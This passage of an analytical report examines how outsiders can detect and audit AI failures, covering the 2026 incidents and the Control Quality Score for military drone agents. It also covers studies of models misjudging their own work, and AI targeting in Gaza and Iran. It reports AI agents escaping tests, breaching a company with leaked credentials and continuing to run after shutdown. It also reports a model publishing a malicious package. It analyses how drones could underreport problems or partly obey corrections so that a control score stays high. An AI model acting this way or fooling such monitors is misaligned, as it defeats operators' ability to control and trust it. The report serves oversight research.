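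Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) write in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that AI developers control the terms of most outside evaluations. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in September to embed evaluators in their labs, and the paper reports early tensions over what those evaluators may publish.

### Searching public records for stray agents

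Outsiders could also look for AI agents outside human control without the developer's cooperation. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) proposed this in *Signals in the Noise* in June, a few weeks before the Hugging Face attack. Their method comes from open-source intelligence, which draws conclusions from information anyone can obtain, such as internet address records, company filings and public posts. After interviewing 14 specialists, they listed 12 kinds of trace that such a system might leave.

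A proposed international monitoring body, funded from outside the AI industry, would collect and compare three priority kinds of evidence: conversations published by users in which an AI system deceives or manipulates them, technical records showing that a system has made unexpected connections or copied itself elsewhere, and mismatches between what a system reports to its operators and what it does.

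The 2026 incidents are a hard test for external oversight. OpenAI's test agents had no ordinary users, so nobody could have published a conversation with them, but they did leave traces in public places. On 26 May, more than six weeks before the attack, OpenAI agents in an unrelated training run set up a small web application on Hugging Face's site. During the attack, agents stored files in an account at another company. But an outsider who found these traces would have seen somebody using leaked credentials, with little to suggest that an AI system was acting without permission.

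In the Medicare case, the evidence was in the portal's own records and on an internal server, where the public could not see it. Outsiders had a better chance of detecting Anthropic's case. According to Anadolu Agency, one of the company's models published a malicious package in a public software library, and the package ran on 15 systems. Somebody scanning the library could have found the package, but could not have told from it alone that an AI had published it unprompted.

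Open sources might therefore have revealed that something was wrong in two of the three cases, but probably not that a developer had lost control. Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge that open sources alone cannot detect loss of control in real time or with high confidence, that much of the best evidence is private, and that nobody has validated their methods on real incidents. They also rate detecting unexpected connections as low in feasibility unless regulators can obtain private data. That rating is hard to reconcile with their claim that none of the three priorities depends on cooperation from AI developers.

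The technical signal they favour most is traffic to the few companies that run advanced models. Monitoring that traffic may not have helped in this case, because the agents belonged to one of those companies.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI responded mainly by expanding its monitoring of chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. It had focused on agents that write code for its staff, and now aims to cover every model connected to tools. The system should notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying, and the most severe alerts page somebody at any hour. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody responds.

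OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. METR and Redwood had no mandate to check such claims. The June alert suggests that earlier warning would not have been enough. The rule about pausing is probably the more valuable change, because responders who needed a reason to stop in June now need a reason to continue. Practical drift could still weaken the rule if staff see dozens of false alarms and start dismissing them by habit.

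OpenAI also replied that safeguards on its commercial products, which were off during these tests, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. But OpenAI took time to regain control even after it knew what had happened. By 23 July staff had reported that every job using the main model's family was shut down, but on 29 July they found another version still running.

### On a military network

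Several of these conditions would exist in a military cyber unit. Its agents' job would be to attack, so an alert about hacking would again have an innocent explanation, and staff would have a mission to finish. People may also be slow to suspect that an agent has left a classified network, because such networks are meant to be isolated.

An adversary might respond very differently from Hugging Face, which told the public, went to the police and compared evidence with a company it had no particular reason to suspect. An adversary might never notice the intruder, or might notice and keep quiet, either to hide a weakness or to watch what the agent did next. It might also mistake an accident for a deliberate attack. In its first disclosure, Hugging Face considered whether somebody had bypassed the safeguards on a commercial model or was running an unrestricted open one, but not whether an agent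 had escaped from a test. A rival state would have even less reason to consider that explanation, and its retaliation could be the first sign that anything had gone wrong.

There would also be fewer public traces. Bollinger and colleagues note that outsiders can see less when an organisation runs agents on its own machines. The remaining method is to search old records, which is how OpenAI found the Medicare breach. A military would need to keep complete logs where agents cannot alter them, and give access to someone outside the unit that ran the agents. OpenAI began its search partly because of the events at Hugging Face. A military whose victims stay silent would have to schedule such searches without waiting for a complaint.

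## Can a military AI agent report its own loss of control?

Searching old logs reveals a loss of control only after the event, but a commander would want to know during the mission. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes a governance framework for military AI agents built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. The framework centres on the Control Quality Score (CQS), a running measure of human control from 0 to 1 that a commander would watch during the mission. Sahoo argues that debate on military AI has treated human control as something a system either has or lacks, whereas a score can show control weakening while there is still time to act. However, several of the readings used to calculate the score would come from the agents themselves.

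### Six failures and six measures

Sahoo identifies six ways people can lose control of military AI agents and proposes a measure for each. Agents take orders in ordinary language, so an agent may interpret an order differently from the officer who gave it, particularly if an enemy has planted false intelligence. To test for this, a panel of officers writes down what each of a set of sample orders means. Evaluators then rate how much the agent's interpretation of each order differs from the panel's, from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different).

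An agent may also accept a correction and then plan around it, so that its behaviour barely changes. The system measures this by the share of the intended change that happens. The agent may instead trust its own evidence over the operator's judgement. To detect this, the system compares the agent's confidence with the operator's for each key assessment on a list and takes the largest gap.

Small steps, each harmless and authorised, can add up to something nobody can undo. Every action therefore has an irreversibility score, from 0 for looking something up in a database to 1 for transmitting permission to release a weapon. The commander sets a budget for the total, and an agent that has used it up must stop and ask. On a long mission, the operator's understanding of the agent can also go out of date, so the agent regularly sends summaries of its beliefs and plans, and a clock measures the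 time since the last summary the operator confirmed.

The sixth failure affects swarms. One compromised drone behaves oddly, the others become defensive and harder to correct, and this makes them look odd too. The swarm measure counts the drones that answered the latest test command correctly and are following their orders.

| Reading | Formula | Alert below |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretation | 1 − average distance between intended and actual meaning | 0.7 |
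| Correction | (actual change ÷ intended change) ÷ target ratio, at most 1 | 0.6 |
| Belief | 1 − (widest confidence gap ÷ maximum gap), at least 0 | 0.6 |
| Budget | 1 − (irreversibility spent ÷ budget), at least 0 | 0.3 |
| Freshness | 1 − (time since last summary ÷ maximum time), at least 0 | 0.5 |
| Swarm | responsive and consistent drones ÷ all drones | 0.7 |

The CQS is the lowest of the six readings. An average would let five good readings hide a bad one.

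The test commands, which Sahoo calls control probes, are small, harmless orders, such as turning a secondary sensor slightly. An agent must not be able to tell them from routine orders, or it could obey the probes and resist the orders that matter. Sahoo expects an agent to start ignoring minor orders before major ones, but offers no evidence for this.

| CQS | Level | What happens |
|---|---|---|
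| Above 0.8 | Normal | The mission continues |
| 0.6–0.8 | Elevated monitoring | More summaries and probes |
| 0.4–0.6 | Restricted | Reversible actions only, with the budget frozen |
| 0.2–0.4 | Minimal | The agent holds position and needs permission for each action |
| Below 0.2 | Safe state | The agent returns to base, holds position or powers down |

The alert thresholds and the response levels don't fit together well. Restrictions begin once the agent has spent more than 40 percent of its budget, but the commander gets no budget alert until it has spent more than 70 percent. By then the CQS is below 0.3 and the agent has lost nearly all its autonomy.

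### Eight drones over a river crossing

Sahoo illustrates the framework with a hypothetical mission, and the paper includes no field data. Eight surveillance drones watch a contested river crossing, each with an irreversibility budget of 5. The CQS equals the lowest reading, which at the start is 0.92, for correction, so the mission proceeds normally.

At minute 23, an enemy feeds the drones false sensor data that suggests a valuable target near the crossing. Three drones treat the data as real. Their confidence diverges from the operator's, and the belief reading falls to 0.64, which lowers the CQS. The commander gets an alert, asks for more frequent summaries and sends the three drones a probe.

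At minute 28 the commander tells all the drones to ignore the target. Two of the three comply, but the third acknowledges the order and moves only 40 percent of its sensor time away from the target. The belief reading drops to 0.58, which lowers the CQS below 0.6, so the system limits all eight drones to reversible actions.

At minute 33 the commander resets the stubborn drone's beliefs about the target, and the drone rebuilds them from sources the operator has verified. The CQS recovers to 0.71, then to 0.86 at minute 45, after a scheduled summary. A review follows the mission because Sahoo requires one whenever the score falls below 0.6.

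Some of these numbers don't follow from the formulas. The swarm reading is still a perfect 1.0 at minute 28, but it should be 0.875 because one drone in eight is not following its orders. The budget reading is 0.71 at minute 33. A drone cannot recover budget it has used, so the CQS can reach 0.86 only if the commander enlarges the budget, which the scenario doesn't mention. These errors don't undermine the idea, but they suggest the score is far from ready for use, and Sahoo acknowledges that the measures still need empirical calibration.

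### Which readings come from the agent

STPA, the hazard analysis that Barrett and colleagues apply to AI, is a systematic way to look for weak points in such an arrangement. Analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could cause them, then draw the control loops. They list the commands that could be unsafe and ask why a controller might give them. A command can be unsafe because it is missing, unneeded, badly timed, or applied for too long or too short a time. For the drones, the most worrying case is a missing restriction at minute 28.

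A commander would probably fail to impose that restriction if they misunderstood the drones. Barrett and colleagues list several ways this can happen with an AI system. The system may pursue a goal that differs slightly from the intended one in a way tests didn't reveal, or behave well only during tests. It may be more or less capable than its controller thinks. Conditions may have changed since training without the monitoring detecting it. An AI system acting to avoid oversight could also tamper with the feedback.

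Better feedback would not fix everything. Barrett and colleagues also describe controllers who know they should stop a system but won't, because they depend on it. A commander with no other view of the river crossing might be in that position. Their analysis covers a human controlling a single system, and leaves out the regulators above the controller and interactions between agents.

The reliability of the CQS depends heavily on where each reading comes from. The belief reading uses the confidence that the agent reports, and the budget reading uses the agent's own running total of its irreversible actions. A clock measures freshness, but the agent writes the summaries, and an inaccurate summary delivered on time gets the same freshness score as an accurate one.

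The correction and swarm readings are based mainly on behaviour. An observer can in principle see whether a drone has turned its sensor, whatever the drone reports, but this independent check is lost if the only record of the sensor's position comes from the drone. It is less clear whether the interpretation reading is based on behaviour or self-report. Before deployment, evaluators judge interpretation mainly from the agent's actions. In flight, no panel has written down what each order means, and Sahoo doesn't explain how the system would update the reading. The most likely source is the agent's own account.

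The following test uses numbers from the scenario in Sahoo's paper but is not in the paper itself. At minute 28, the readings are 0.91 for interpretation, 0.67 for correction, 0.58 for belief, 0.71 for budget, 0.80 for freshness and 1.0 for swarm. Suppose the stubborn drone misreports its confidence, perhaps only because it judges it badly, so that the belief reading is 0.95, as it was at the start. The CQS, which is the lowest reading, is then 0.67 instead of 0.58. As a result, the system never restricts the drones, and the mandatory review never happens.

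The commander would still have some warning, because a score of 0.67 calls for closer monitoring. The outcome would be worse if all three deceived drones misreported from minute 23, which is plausible if they run the same model. The CQS would then be 0.85, which counts as normal, so the commander would get no alert and have no particular reason to issue the correction that exposed the stubborn drone. Routine probes would continue, but the drones might obey every one, because an order to turn a secondary sensor doesn't conflict with a belief about a target. The behavioural evidence therefore depends partly on the self-reports, because they prompt the commander to look for it.

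The correction reading is also more lenient than it looks. A drone that obeys 40 percent of a correction scores 0.67, above the alert threshold of 0.6, apparently because the scenario divides 0.4 by a target of 0.6. With that target, a drone could ignore up to 64 percent of an order without triggering an alert. Elsewhere in the scenario, the reading is just the fraction of the correction obeyed. Calculated that way, it would be 0.40 at minute 28, and the system would restrict the drones whatever they reported about their beliefs. Whether the behavioural evidence alone is enough to trigger restrictions therefore depends on a target that Sahoo never specifies.

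### Models judging their own work

The evidence on how often an agent would misreport like this comes from commercial and openly available models, mostly doing programming tasks. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate code changes and other actions. They compared how a model rated an action that appeared as its own earlier work in a conversation with how it rated the same action when a user presented it in a new conversation.

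In a new conversation, a model rated working code above faulty code 99 percent of the time (guessing would give 50). When it rated code straight after writing it, the figure fell to 89 percent if the rating came in the same reply and 92 percent if it came in the next. Its ratings rose mainly for the faulty code. In another test, hidden instructions tricked models into writing insecure code, and in one setting a model was five times as likely to approve that code when it was presented as the model's own work. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 when the leak was presented as its own action.

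Neither telling a model that it had written the code nor giving it more time to reason made much difference. The bias came from where the code appeared in the conversation, and moving the work to a new conversation is an easy way to largely avoid it. Noticing the bias is harder, because the same flawed format scored 99 percent when the code came from another model. A procurement agency that tested an agent's self-assessment on a standard set of examples could therefore miss the problem. Khullar and colleagues used short, simple exchanges, so the size of the effect over a long mission is unknown.

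Starting a new conversation doesn't fix overconfidence, however. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 programming tasks that typically required changes to about four files. A separate agent running the same model then inspected each result and estimated the chance that it was correct.

| Model | Average predicted success | Actual success |
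|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Kaddour and colleagues also asked for estimates partway through the tasks, which is closer to what the CQS would need. The GPT and Claude agents usually became less confident as they worked, but their confidence fell by about the same amount whether they were heading for success or failure, so the drop was not a useful warning.

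When reviewers were told to look for bugs, the share of failed tasks they gave at least a 70 percent chance of success fell from 72 to 45 percent across the models. For GPT, the share fell only because it lowered its estimates for all work, including good work.

Using another company's model as the judge might add less independence than it seems to. Before any work began, the three models' predictions of whether a task would succeed matched 87 percent of the time, and only 13 percent of those matching predictions were right. When the models were instructed to look for problems, their predictions matched on 44 percent of tasks, and 38 percent of the matching predictions were right.

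### Reports on internal states

A drone that overrates its work might still notice that something had gone wrong inside it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026), at Anthropic, tested whether language models could notice such a problem by tampering with them as they ran. Lindsey recorded a model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, in response to a request about one of 50 words. Subtracting the model's average activations for other words left a pattern representing that word. Lindsey then added the pattern to the model's activations while asking whether it detected an injected thought.

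At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected an injected pattern for a word and named the word about 20 percent of the time. It raised no false alarms in 100 runs without an injection. An alarm from such a monitor would be strong evidence of tampering, but a clean report would lower a prior 10 percent chance of tampering only to about 8 percent. In one run, the model reported detecting nothing and added "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed" while the pattern for "ocean" was active.

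Lindsey had also told these models in the prompt that somebody might inject thoughts. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested awareness of the injection. A drone operator would usually have to ask this vaguer question. The most capable models in the study generally did best, so later models may do better.

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) tested eight smaller models, with stricter controls and more than 78,000 measurements. The models' answers correctly distinguished runs in which their computation had been altered from runs in which it hadn't 50.07 percent of the time, no better than guessing. Yet a simple classifier that read the models' activations detected the change with 95.8 percent accuracy in one model and 75 percent in another. A model that Ferrara trained specifically to report such changes got all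 200 test cases right. The models without this training therefore contained the information but didn't put it into their answers. Ferrara leaves open whether larger or closed models would do better.

Other experiments mostly support the same conclusion. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), an injected state that the paper labels pain changed a model's behaviour and remained readable in its activations, but when asked about it, the model produced almost no more reports than in control runs. *Latent Introspection* (2026) argues that models can detect injections, but found that the probability of a "yes" to a direct question rose only from 0.2 to 0.3 percent. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the overall evidence mixed. It cites one encouraging experiment, in which a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour.

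*Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) found that models that process images frequently reported an injected idea as something visible in the picture. This may be the most worrying result for a drone with a camera, because the operator would receive a confident report of a vehicle with no hint of an internal fault.

### Confidence in unfamiliar conditions

Sahoo's belief reading requires agents to report calibrated confidence: events an agent gives a 70 percent chance should happen about 70 percent of the time. Some models now do this quite well. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, including some with unknowable answers, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day.

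The researchers averaged the squared gap between each model's stated confidence and the result, so a lower score is better. Someone who guessed every answer and said so would score 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse than that. The best two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.103, slightly better than the one human volunteer's 0.105. On the unknowable questions, the best models were, if anything, too cautious.

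That is the best evidence here for self-reported confidence, but a battlefield is a harder setting. The enemy's false data at the river crossing looked like good evidence, whereas a question about a kiosk is obviously unanswerable. Training on familiar problems helps only partly. *CALIBER* (2026) describes a method for training models to state better-calibrated confidence on mathematics problems. The improvement carried over to science and general-knowledge questions, but calibration there remained difficult.

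Another option is to read the agent's confidence from its activations instead of asking the agent. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that models have a well-calibrated internal signal of whether an answer is right, but that the confidence they state is almost unrelated to it. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) used activations to predict whether agents would complete programming and database tasks. These predictions were consistently better than those based on the agents' output alone, though the models tested were fairly small.

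Barrett and colleagues think that techniques for probing an AI's internals belong more in development than in operation, but these results suggest that live readings deserve a trial in the CQS, where they could replace the agent's report of its own confidence. The readings would require access to the model's internals, which a developer may refuse to give an outsider, and someone would have to check that the classifier still worked in the field. They also wouldn't reveal an error the agent had failed to detect, because if a drone accepted false sensor data as true, its internal readings would probably indicate confidence too.

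### Who would check the score

Sahoo anticipates part of the problem by having the governance system, rather than the agent, impose the restrictions, so an agent cannot reason its way out of them. Sahoo calls all five levels "architecturally enforced", but describes cutting off an agent's tools only for scores below 0.4. National regulators would audit the interpretation tests before deployment, set standards for reporting confidence and classifying irreversible actions, and conduct or oversee the review after an incident.

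These safeguards leave a gap during the mission. Developers build the instruments that produce the six readings, procurement agencies verify them, and commanders watch the dashboard. Sahoo gives regulators no role in checking the live score. They would become involved in a particular mission only through the review, which depends on the score falling below 0.6. If the score is wrongly high, nobody outside the chain of command has a reason to investigate.

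The commander also has a stake in the score, because a review may find the commander at fault. Yet the commander sets the budget, decides when to send probes and initiates that review. Doubling a drone's budget from 5 to 10 would raise a budget reading of 0.71 to about 0.86 without giving anyone more control over the drone.

Sahoo considers attacks on the score that would trick the system into restricting healthy drones, resetting sound beliefs or isolating working members of a swarm. To make such attacks harder, Sahoo suggests keeping the thresholds secret and varying them at random. But an enemy who had already fooled the drones would want the score to stay high, and false sensor data alone might keep it there. The belief reading measures whether the drone and the operator agree, so it stays close to 1 if the same data deceives both.

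An outside body could find some of the failures that the score misses by reviewing missions on which the score never fell. Suppose that control weakens on 50 of 1,000 missions, and the score drops below 0.6 on 30 of them and on no others. Reviewers who examine only low-scoring missions will see those 30 and find that the score was right every time. The other 20 are among the 970 missions on which the score stayed at 0.6 or above. If a regulator picked 100 of those 970 at random, it would have about an 89 percent chance of including at least one of the 20, though its staff would still have to recognise the problem.

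The regulator would need the right to choose missions without the commander's agreement and the expertise to recalculate the readings from raw data. It would also need logs that the agents could not alter, because Sahoo's reviews would reconstruct events partly from the agents' own logs.

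## Targeting software in Gaza and Iran: who checks the error rate

A random sample can reveal errors that nobody has complained about. Israeli intelligence officers say their army checked such a sample in October 2023, before it let staff rely on an AI system called Lavender to select people for bombing in Gaza. But the army's own staff judged the sample, and nobody outside the army can repeat the check. The US military has published no comparable error rate for Maven, its targeting software, in the 2026 war with Iran.

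### Lavender's 90 percent

The main public account of Lavender is +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation with the Israeli outlet Local Call that relies on six unnamed intelligence officers. They said that Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. The system was trained on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and it gave higher scores to people who resembled them. Anyone above a threshold became a potential target. At its peak, the system marked 37,000 people.

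About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of Lavender's selections by hand and found that 90 percent were linked to Hamas. From then on, according to the officers, the army let them treat a selection almost as an order, without having to look at the raw intelligence or ask why the system had picked somebody.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects this account. It told the Guardian that it has no AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether someone is one. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives whom it may attack. Its directives require analysts to verify each target independently, and its procedures call for a separate assessment of military advantage and civilian harm for each one.

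Part of the disagreement may arise because officers can skip a check that a directive requires. The denial that the IDF uses AI to make predictions is harder to reconcile with footage +972 obtained of a 2023 lecture. In it, the head of an Israeli military AI centre described software that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants and ranks the results. However, he was discussing a 2021 operation, and he too said that people make the final decisions. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that outsiders cannot fully judge the reported claims unless the IDF opens its systems to them.

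Suppose the officers are right, and the sample contained 300 people, of whom 30 had no link to Hamas. The measured error rate would be 10 percent, with a standard error of √(0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 300), or about 1.7 percentage points. A 95 percent confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side, from roughly 7 to 13 percent. If a rate in that range applied to all 37,000 people, Lavender wrongly marked between about 2,500 and 5,000 of them.

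A sample of 3,000 would narrow the interval to about 9 to 11 percent, but the estimate would still apply only to people like those in the sample. A senior officer whom +972 calls B. said that the army lowered the threshold when targets ran short, and that when the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, Lavender began marking police officers and civil defence workers. Suppose 20,000 people were above the original threshold, 10 percent of them wrongly marked, and a lower threshold added 17,000 more, 30 percent of them wrongly marked. The overall error rate would be 19 percent, even if the original check had been perfectly accurate.

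The checkers may also have misjudged some of the sample. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data. If the checkers used the same loose definition, they would have counted such people as correct selections. If 30 of the 270 apparent successes were such people, a stricter definition would double the error rate to 20 percent. An outside auditor would have to judge the cases again to discover this.

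Even if the 90 percent figure were correct, it would not measure how often the resulting strikes killed the right person. +972's sources said strikes sometimes hit a house when the target was out. Two of them said the army had allowed officers to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant.

### Twenty seconds per person

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, checking only that the person was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their military wings. He said staff had checked more thoroughly at first, but stopped when Lavender seemed to be right most of the time. At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve all 37,000 people in about 206 hours, or about five working weeks.

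This check could catch a mistake only if Lavender had marked a woman. It could also fail for the same reason Lavender did. According to B., a common error occurred when a militant gave his phone to his son, his brother or another man. Lavender had linked the phone to the militant, and the officer checking the target heard a male voice and approved the strike.

Automation bias probably explains only part of this. B. said his superiors shouted at officers to produce more targets, and the army had allowed them to skip the fuller checks. Training officers to be more sceptical of software would not have given them the time or the authority to act on their doubts.

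### Maven and the school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The number of dead is uncertain. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* cites a Bloomberg report that 123 children were killed. A UN mission counted 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), and Michigan Public (2026) reported at least 165.

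The US used Maven extensively in the war on Iran. The software, made by the American company Palantir, combines satellite images, radar signals and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. It also proposes which unit should strike a target and with what weapons, as Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* explains, citing the Pentagon's chief AI officer. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. In earlier conflicts, staff took hours to prepare target lists, but with Maven they did much of that work in minutes, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, which also cites Bloomberg.

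The Pentagon has not published its investigation of the Minab strike, so the public knows its findings only from officials who spoke to reporters, mostly anonymously. They agree that the basic error was that the Defense Intelligence Agency still listed the school building, which had once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, as a military target. Satellite images show that between 2013 and 2016 the building was fenced off from the base and given bright paint and playgrounds, according to Just Security. An analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*.

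Officials involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg that some staff at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, had relied too heavily on AI and had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. The Pentagon had also cut the teams that assess risks to civilians, and nobody from those teams had reviewed the site. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there was no evidence its software had failed.

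The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a rather different account that three sources gave CNN. They said the Pentagon's target-development platform had repeatedly warned staff to recheck outdated intelligence, and officials ignored the warnings for "expediency". Both accounts could be true if they concern different staff or different software, but they suggest different remedies. Better warnings might help if staff wrongly assumed that software would warn them, but more warnings probably wouldn't help if staff ignored the ones they had.

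Whether AI contributed to the strike in any other way is unproven. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported in March that former officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed a target list that people had compiled over decades. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the site. Both reports could be true, since the software could have recommended a site that people had mislabelled. No public evidence shows that AI chose the school independently, or that staff working without Maven would have noticed the mistake.

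David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. Even if he is right, automation bias could still have influenced that person's decision.

### Why the battlefield gives weak feedback

After a strike, the attacker's analysts typically compare images to see whether the weapon hit the intended building. If their database wrongly lists a school as a naval facility, that error can cause the strike and then make a precise hit on the school look like a success. Misses can also go unnoticed where the attacker has nobody on the ground, and people killed because they were misidentified cannot correct the record.

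So many people died at Minab that the mistake was hard to hide. Some Pentagon staff reportedly knew within hours that the US was responsible. The administration at first tried to blame Iran, but weapons analysts identified fragments of a Tomahawk, a missile Iran does not have. A strike on one misidentified man at home would be much less likely to attract such attention. One known mistake among the first 1,000 targets doesn't imply an error rate of 0.1 percent, because other mistakes may be undiscovered.

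The IDF says it investigates "exceptional incidents", but this would not yield an error rate because ordinary strikes would go unexamined. It also says commanders must judge whether expected civilian harm is proportionate from the information available before a strike, not from the results. This is a reasonable way to judge commanders, who can act only on what is known at the time, but the results are the only evidence of how often the targeting software was wrong.

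### Who could obtain what

| Investigators | Evidence they could obtain | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Military | Staff interviews, targeting records, software logs | Superiors decide what to publish |
| UN bodies | Testimony, images, public records | They cannot compel a state to hand over files |
| Journalists | Video, satellite images, leaks | They often cannot check leaks against the records |
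| Courts | Records, if they can order disclosure | Jurisdiction and state secrecy |

The military investigators of the Minab strike had by far the best access. They planned to interview everyone involved, including the planners, the commanders and those who carried it out, according to Michigan Public. But the Pentagon has not made their findings public. In October, Hegseth's advisers told staff that the report would not be released until after the midterm elections on 3 November at the earliest. By then it had been nearly finished for months, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), which relays Bloomberg.

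Congress controls the defence budget, but it could not easily overcome this. In June, ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026) described an attempt to use that control. 72news.ru (2026), a Russian outlet relaying The Atlantic, reported that in late November the Pentagon had still not stated the cause of the strike and had refused to let two senators, one from each party, visit American bases in the region. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet relaying the same report, adds in *Pentagon Limits Congressional Oversight of Iran War* (2026) that military officials restricted the information they gave to government watchdogs.

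A UN fact-finding mission had no such access to American staff, but it published an 18-page report. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the US had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, at Minab and in a strike on Lamerd that killed 22 people. The finding is not binding. It may become evidence in a later international case, though US non-membership of the International Criminal Court would be an obstacle. A legal finding about two strikes also cannot establish how often the software was wrong across thousands of others.

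Journalists and human rights groups did surprisingly well with public evidence. The Associated Press (2026) reconstructed the attack from video, open sources, human rights reports and interviews inside and outside Iran. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings, according to Albergotti, so an outsider could have found online what was missing from the targeting database. Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four Israeli digital tools used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. These methods can expose a bad strike or a weak source of data, but investigators would need the full list of targets and a random sample from it to measure an error rate.

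### Learning from harm, and the case for software

Some failures may come to light only in use. To stop them from recurring, Jonathan Kwik of the Asser Institute, a centre for international law in The Hague, proposes that militaries review a system again as they learn more about how it behaves. *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems* (Kwik, 2025) also argues that commanders should watch for new failures during an operation and respond to them while it continues.

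In one of Kwik's hypothetical cases, officers under pressure write urgent messages to a chatbot that helps them analyse targets. The chatbot treats the urgency as an instruction to put speed before accuracy, and misidentifies civilians as targets. Earlier tests had not revealed this behaviour. Kwik accepts that the first deaths might be an accident, but argues that the military could prevent many of the later deaths by reporting the failure, analysing it and changing how officers use the system.

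In this example, the warning comes from a non-governmental organisation a month after officers started using the chatbot. The proposal therefore depends on somebody noticing the harm, and on the news reaching people who can change the system. The analyst's 2019 note about Minab never reached such people. Kwik also assumes that militaries act in good faith, and presents the framework as good practice rather than a binding legal duty.

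After Minab, Palantir added tools to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target for anything that might rule it out. A person familiar with the tools told Bloomberg that they had already found some anomalies, but outsiders cannot tell how well the tools work without knowing how many anomalies they missed.

The military argument for such software is that humans also make mistakes. B. told +972 that he trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Albergotti argues that software probably would not have made the mistake at Minab, because it can compare far more images and public records than a human analyst. This is plausible for a site that changed visibly over several years, but only if someone uses the software to make the comparison.

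Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 showed the Maven software correctly identifying objects about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, according to Air Force Times. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30 percent. These figures are old and measure object recognition, so they are weak evidence of how well the current system would check whether a building is still a military base.

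Software could also make fewer mistakes per target and still cause more wrongful strikes, because it allows a military to attack many more targets. If unaided staff are wrong about 10 percent of 100 targets, they make 10 mistakes. If software halves the error rate but raises the number of targets to 1,000, the total rises to 50 mistakes.

To compare targeting with and without the software fairly, a military would have to give both groups of staff the same past cases and ask someone independent to establish what each site really was. If the testers took their answers from the existing database, they would count the Minab school as a correct target.

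## Who chooses and pays the auditor

A fair test of targeting software would need an independent person to judge the results, and that person's independence depends partly on who hires them. In most industries that use outside auditors, the audited organisation chooses and pays the auditor. The best evidence on how this affects audit results comes from a randomised experiment with polluting factories in Gujarat, India, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013).

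Economists treat auditing as a principal-agent problem. The principal, such as a company's shareholders, relies on an agent, such as its managers, whose work the principal cannot watch. The managers have reasons to make their work look better than it is, so the shareholders want an auditor to check it. But the auditor is also an agent whose work the shareholders cannot watch. If the managers choose and pay the auditor, its income depends on the people it is checking. For a military AI system, the principal might be a parliament, and the agents a defence ministry and its contractors.

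The usual explanation for biased audits is that clients rehire lenient auditors. The management scholar Max Bazerman and his co-authors argued that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. If this were the only cause of bias, paying and supervising auditors differently might achieve little.

### Audits that cost less than the measurements

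Gujarat's High Court introduced the audits in 1996 because inspections by the state regulator had failed to enforce pollution limits. Every year, plants likely to pollute heavily had to hire a certified audit firm. Its staff visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator.

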